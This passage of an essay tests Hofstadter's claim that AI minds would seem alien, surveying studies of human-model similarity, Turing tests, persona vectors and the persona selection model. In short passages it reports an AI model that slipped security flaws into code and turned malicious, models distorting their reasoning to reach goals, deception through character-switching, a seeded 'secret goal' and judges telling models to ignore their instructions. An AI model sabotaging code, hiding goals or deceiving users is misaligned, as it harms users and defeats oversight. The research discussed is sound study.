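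These results make it hard to maintain that models divide up the world in a wholly foreign way, but they are weaker evidence on whether models differ from people more than people differ from each other. The 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible sets of three, and no one can judge more than a tiny fraction of them, so researchers have to build the human map by pooling many people's answers. Pooling removes most of the disagreement between individuals, which must be measured to test Hofstadter's claim. The study of word ratings by Xu and colleagues was more useful for this because it compared models with individual people.

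### Choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did. In almost every experiment, it also beat the models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task. When the researchers had Centaur play one of the games itself, its repeated runs showed a range of strategies similar to the range among people, which a model that only reproduced average human behavior could not have done.

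Critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without resembling people. Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can do well partly by picking up that person's habits. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accepted that Centaur predicts well but found that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's when it generated its own choices. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave it a memory test in which it recalled 256 digits, whereas most people recall about seven.

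Further training brought Centaur's choices much closer to people's, at least in the kinds of experiment it was trained on. The memory test suggests that the resemblance may not extend far beyond those kinds of experiment.

### How much models resemble each other

Models differ from each other less than people do, as the last row of the table above shows. In an early example, Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.793 between two image-recognition networks with quite different designs, well above the figures for pairs of people.

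Shared training data seem to explain much of this. On line drawings, Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of different designs that had learned from the same images scored 0.68, while two of the same design that had learned from different images scored only 0.10. (On silhouettes the figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so the effect is not universal.)

Different language models also give similar answers. For the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Across a larger set of open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

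People also produce clichés, so these figures need a human baseline. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett supplied one by giving standard creativity tests to people and to models from several companies. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, another 2025 paper, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that uses one model to check another's work may therefore get less protection from errors than it would from a human checker.

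A single model's answers can vary too little to represent a population. Qi and colleagues chose the older GPT-3.5 partly because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer, while people in any country disagree.

### When similar answers have different causes

The distances discussed so far are between answers, but similar answers can come from different processes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who was once Hofstadter's doctoral student, considers AI a form of "alien intelligence" because it works through non-human mechanisms. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that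 seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without realising it. Psychologists discovered this only by changing the conditions, for example by using questioners who did not know the answer.

Changing a test can also expose a difference in models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a classic puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate inside. GPT-3.5 solved it. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the puzzle to make the bag transparent, the model often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Later work traced many such errors to the model's poor grasp of what transparency implies, and stating that the person could see the contents corrected many of them. The model could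 apparently keep track of beliefs but failed to infer that someone can see what is in a transparent bag, which hardly any adult would fail to do.

### Where the claim holds

Image-recognition networks in 2020 and 2021 differed from people in their mistakes more than people differed from each other, as Hofstadter had speculated. The speculation still holds for most models in the 2026 silhouette test, but not for the best four. On values, it fails for GPT on the main dimensions of the World Values Survey but holds on two lesser ones, at least among national averages. For concepts, there is strong evidence that AI and people resemble each other, but not enough to settle whether they differ more than people do among themselves. For choices, the answer differs between the experiments Centaur was trained on and a simple memory test.

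The result also depends on which people researchers sample. Suppose a model sits exactly at the American average, and the average in another country is 1.5 standard deviations away on every trait. The model would be closer to a random American than another American would be, but further from a random person in the other country than that person's compatriots would be. The claim would therefore be false in the United States and true in the other country.

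The choice of traits matters even more. Psychologists usually ask questions that people answer differently, since a question everyone answers alike can't distinguish one person from another. Choosing questions this way increases the measured distance between people and leaves out traits that nearly all of them share, such as needing sleep, remembering yesterday and being able to hold only one or two conversations at a time. Language models differ from people most on these shared traits. If the psychologist in the five-trait example replaced one trait with memory for digits, a model that recalled 256 of them would be more than a hundred standard deviations from the average, and its scores on the other four traits would hardly affect its overall distance from people. Hofstadter did not say which traits should count, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

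## Whether language models are alien minds

Hofstadter guessed that an AI program would "seem" alien. Most people encounter language models in typed conversation, so that is a reasonable place to start testing his guess.

### How models come across in conversation

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used what most scholars regard as the standard version of Turing's game. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and as the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

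The researchers prompted every language model to convince the judge it was human and gave it useful background, such as recent news. In some games they also gave the model the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak program. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the person.

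| Program | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | takes no prompt | 23% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time, so judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than they picked the real people. In a later round of 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 with the same persona 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

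The persona probably mattered so much because a model's usual character, a polite and very knowledgeable assistant, does not pass well for a human. Judges tended to be right when they picked a partner as the human because it didn't know something. The shorter prompt asked the model to be a convincing human but did not describe one. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

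Chatbots are now so common that a judge may identify a model by its familiar manner rather than by anything alien about it. The judges' questions are better evidence. In half the games, judges asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. If a program's body gave it alien concerns, questions about human experience should have exposed it, yet these were among the least useful for identifying models. Jones and Bergen suggest that training text contains so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that models can easily imitate them. Judges did best when they typed gibberish or told their partner to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

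The test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, so a program can beat real people at it. The researchers told the program to play a slangy nineteen-year-old, and the people might have done as well with the same instruction.

*Who are you?* (2026) extends the imitation game to models personalised to stand in for particular people, whose friends would presumably be harder to fool than strangers. It also describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner. When the partner was a bot, players identified it correctly only 60% of the time.

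### Changing a model's character

Hofstadter thought nobody would be able to tune an intelligent program to act like one person and then like another. A paragraph of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 do this. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a more direct method, changing the activity inside a model.

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers start with a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and a description of it in plain words. Software then writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The researchers record the model's activations during both kinds of reply, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

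persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To test the vector, researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. If the vector controls the trait, adding it should strengthen the trait and subtracting it should weaken it. In two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, adding the vector for "evil" produced talk of unethical acts, and adding the one for flattery produced flattery. The vectors also became active before a reply began, so researchers could use them to predict which character would appear.

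This counts heavily against Hofstadter's forecast, but less heavily against his reason for it. He expected personality to emerge from the workings of the whole program, and in these models it does: nobody programmed in the flattery, and the pattern behind it is spread across many numbers. He was wrong to infer that nobody could therefore find the pattern and turn it up. He was right that traits are hard to isolate. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for bad traits from models that had acquired them in training, the models also became less capable. Adding the vectors during that training worked better, oddly enough, because the training then had less reason to push the model towards the trait itself. (None of the seven traits they studied was cleverness, one of Hofstadter's own examples.)

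A being that can switch characters like this is unlike a person, even if each character is human-like. Human actors also play characters, but each actor has one body, one set of memories and a life outside the role. A model's characters together are more like the cast of a very long novel than like any one person, and it is unclear which of them to compare with people. The default assistant is the obvious choice because it is the one most users meet, but the same network also produced GPT-4.5's shy teenager.

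### The character and what lies behind it

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They argue that this is the right character to study. They think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to ascribe them to the assistant, just as a reader ascribes them to Hamlet.

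Their best evidence is that a model trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This makes sense if training shifts the model towards the kind of person who would sabotage someone's code, and is harder to explain if training only teaches a habit of writing bad code. The broader malice did not appear when the prompts in the training examples asked for insecure code, presumably because a decent person might also write such code on request. Wang and colleagues found an activation pattern in GPT-4o that largely controlled this kind of malice and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

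Models also do things that no sane character would do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the character's "author", just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since human-like behaviour counts in its favour and other behaviour is explained as a bad performance. The explanation also doesn't affect the claim that models are alien, because a failed imitation of a person can still seem very alien.

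The rival "shoggoth" view is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which internet cartoons show holding up a smiling mask. On this view, the network is itself an agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes, and its goals may be inscrutable. Agents can certainly develop without human examples to copy, since networks that started from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by trial and error. Developers also use trial and error in post-training, on a growing scale.

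Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered an easy dice problem if a coin landed heads and asked for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many such cases the version without post-training usually gave the two about equal odds. The model was supposed to be predicting the user's words, so the preference affected text outside the assistant's part of the conversation. This could suggest a shoggoth, a hidden agent with plans of its own, but a reluctance to help poison a city is easy to understand, and the assistant's traits may simply affect everything the network writes. When the researchers typed a request for a cat poem without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a data file and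 continued the file, which is presumably not what a hidden agent would have done.

Another possibility, between these views, is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would lie, since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked, but the user would still be deceived. No individual person deceives this way, though a company might, by sending out a spokesman who hasn't been told the facts. If models work like this, their parts may be easy to understand in human terms even where the whole is not.

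### The argument from how models are made

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed", by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. He argues that because this process differs so much from the one that produces human minds, nobody can assume that the result will hold human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He also thinks machine intelligence is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence, because it surpasses people in some abilities and lags behind them in others.

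Different origins can still lead to similar results, as with the eyes of octopuses and people, which evolved separately. Pachocki objects to relying on a well-chosen persona because it may not survive further training. If developers keep rewarding a model for reaching very hard goals, it can learn to distort its decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed this.

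This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make models safe by giving them a good character. It is weaker evidence that they are alien, because people also often talk themselves into doing what they already wanted to do. Pachocki's argument also differs from Hofstadter's in that it is based on training and abilities, so it would apply equally to a program in a perfect replica of a human body.

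### Concepts that people may lack

A model could be alien in a deeper way if it used concepts that no human has. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call such concepts "xeno-representations" in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which begins with a mathematical argument that they could exist.

A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Any set of these states defines a property that the network has when it is in one of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. There are only about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill a hundred characters with letters and spaces, so nearly all the properties have no description that short.

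If activations can take infinitely many values, some properties have no finite description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all the descriptions and pair each with a different state. One can then build a set that includes each paired state exactly when the property described excludes it. This set differs from every described property in at least one state, so it has no finite description.

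The argument is valid, but the calculation for the toy network also applies to a row of ten light switches, which nobody thinks has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and the model uses it. They say it is an empirical question whether any such representation lies beyond human concepts.

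They do not report finding one. To find one, researchers would have to locate the same internal pattern across many contexts, show that changing it changes the model's behaviour in a specific way, and fail to find a stable human description of it. The paper's examples are imaginary. One is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. Another is whatever might lie halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

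The lack of examples is not strong evidence that there are none. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as deception, and then look for it inside a model, so they mostly find human concepts. Marks and colleagues admit that this bias may make their own theory look better supported than it is. Even a good candidate for a nonhuman concept would be hard to confirm, since researchers might fail to describe a pattern only because they had not yet thought of the right idea. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, for example, and students now learn it in a term.

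Hofstadter's claim covered only programs that are "comprehensible to us". A concept people could never grasp would fall outside it, but one they could learn with effort might be a very good example of what he meant.

### Minds made from human culture

The opposite view is that models are too shaped by human culture to count as alien. Marks and colleagues write that human concepts appear to be the "native language" in which AI assistants operate. Even the robotic parts of a model's character may come from people. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but a machine obsessed with making them is a common example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model was apparently imitating a kind of alien mind that people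 write about.

If this is right, people can change what AI is like by changing what they write about it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text produced worse-behaved assistants, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI produced better-behaved ones. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character the company wants, partly as an attempt to create a new archetype for models to draw on.

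They want a new one because few characters in fiction are at ease with being switched off, having no lasting memory, or working alongside many copies of themselves. A language model needs to be at ease with these things because of how it is housed and run, which is roughly what Hofstadter meant by its "body". His reasoning is strongest for traits that depend on this "body", and the view that culture makes models human-like is weakest there. Learning from human writing also does not make a model like any particular human, since no person has absorbed more than a small fraction of that writing or could argue every side of every dispute in it with equal fluency.

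### No mind to be alien

Some critics think the debate mistakenly assumes that language models are minds. The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has always been a marketing term and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she classes language models as "synthetic media generating machines", alongside programs that make images and video.

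Bender and Alexander Koller had given a more detailed argument in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. When the other islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *The New Yorker* in 2024, that words become language through an intention to communicate, which a dog greeting its owner has and ChatGPT lacks.

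Current models give sensible advice about bears, though Bender could reply that their training text contains a lot about bears. The research on personas is harder to dismiss. It shows that models contain organised patterns that represent traits and control behaviour, so they do more than string together words that often occur together. But it doesn't show that models have an inner life. The persona selection model could be entirely correct about an assistant without one, just as a reader can predict what Hamlet will do without believing that Hamlet exists. Chiang's argument depends on what an intention is. If an intention requires feelings, nothing in this research shows that models have them. If it only requires choosing words to bring about some result, models that carry out long tasks arguably have intentions already.

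### Whether people can recognise an AI program

Hofstadter predicted that people would struggle to tell a real AI program from a merely "weird" one, and he thought the difficulty would come from strangeness. The prediction has come true so far, but for something close to the opposite reason. Experts disagree about whether language models are alien intellects, as Pachocki believes, or machines for producing text, as Bender does. Bender and Chiang distrust the models because their output is so familiar, which they think leads people to read a mind into it.

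The Turing test results add an odd detail. Judges took ELIZA for a person about as often as they took GPT-4o without a persona. Some chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect AI to be rude. They had come to think of AI as bland and polite, so a weird program struck them as human. (Judges compared each program with a person, never with another program, so this is not a direct test of the prediction.)

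### Hofstadter's later opinions

Hofstadter has himself judged language models more than once. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for *The Economist*, he described how he and a colleague asked GPT-3 absurd questions. One was when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model gave a date in October 2017. He called it "cluelessly clueless" and said there were no concepts behind its answers. He criticized it as hollow, not as alien, which puts it on the "weird" side of his old distinction. He allowed that a system combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day form real concepts, but he thought consciousness was at least decades away, while adding that his record at prediction was not impressive.

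A year later, in the 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Amy Jo Kim that it was misleading to call everything ChatGPT produces meaningless. He thought symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and that these systems' words increasingly did. Once he granted that the words had meaning, he felt he had to grant the systems ideas, then thinking, and then "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it we were. Hofstadter's own change of mind, so large within a year, is some evidence for his recognition claim.

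In the same interview he said that these systems resembled human selves in some ways and were "very different" in others. Their speed and breadth of knowledge frightened him, and he did not attribute these differences to the lack of a human body. He feared that AI would soon become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. In 1979 he had guessed that an AI program would seem alien if we could understand it, but by 2023 he was more worried that we would not understand it at all.

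Hofstadter's next public complaint, in *The Atlantic* that July, was about a short essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice on why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought it sounded nothing like him.
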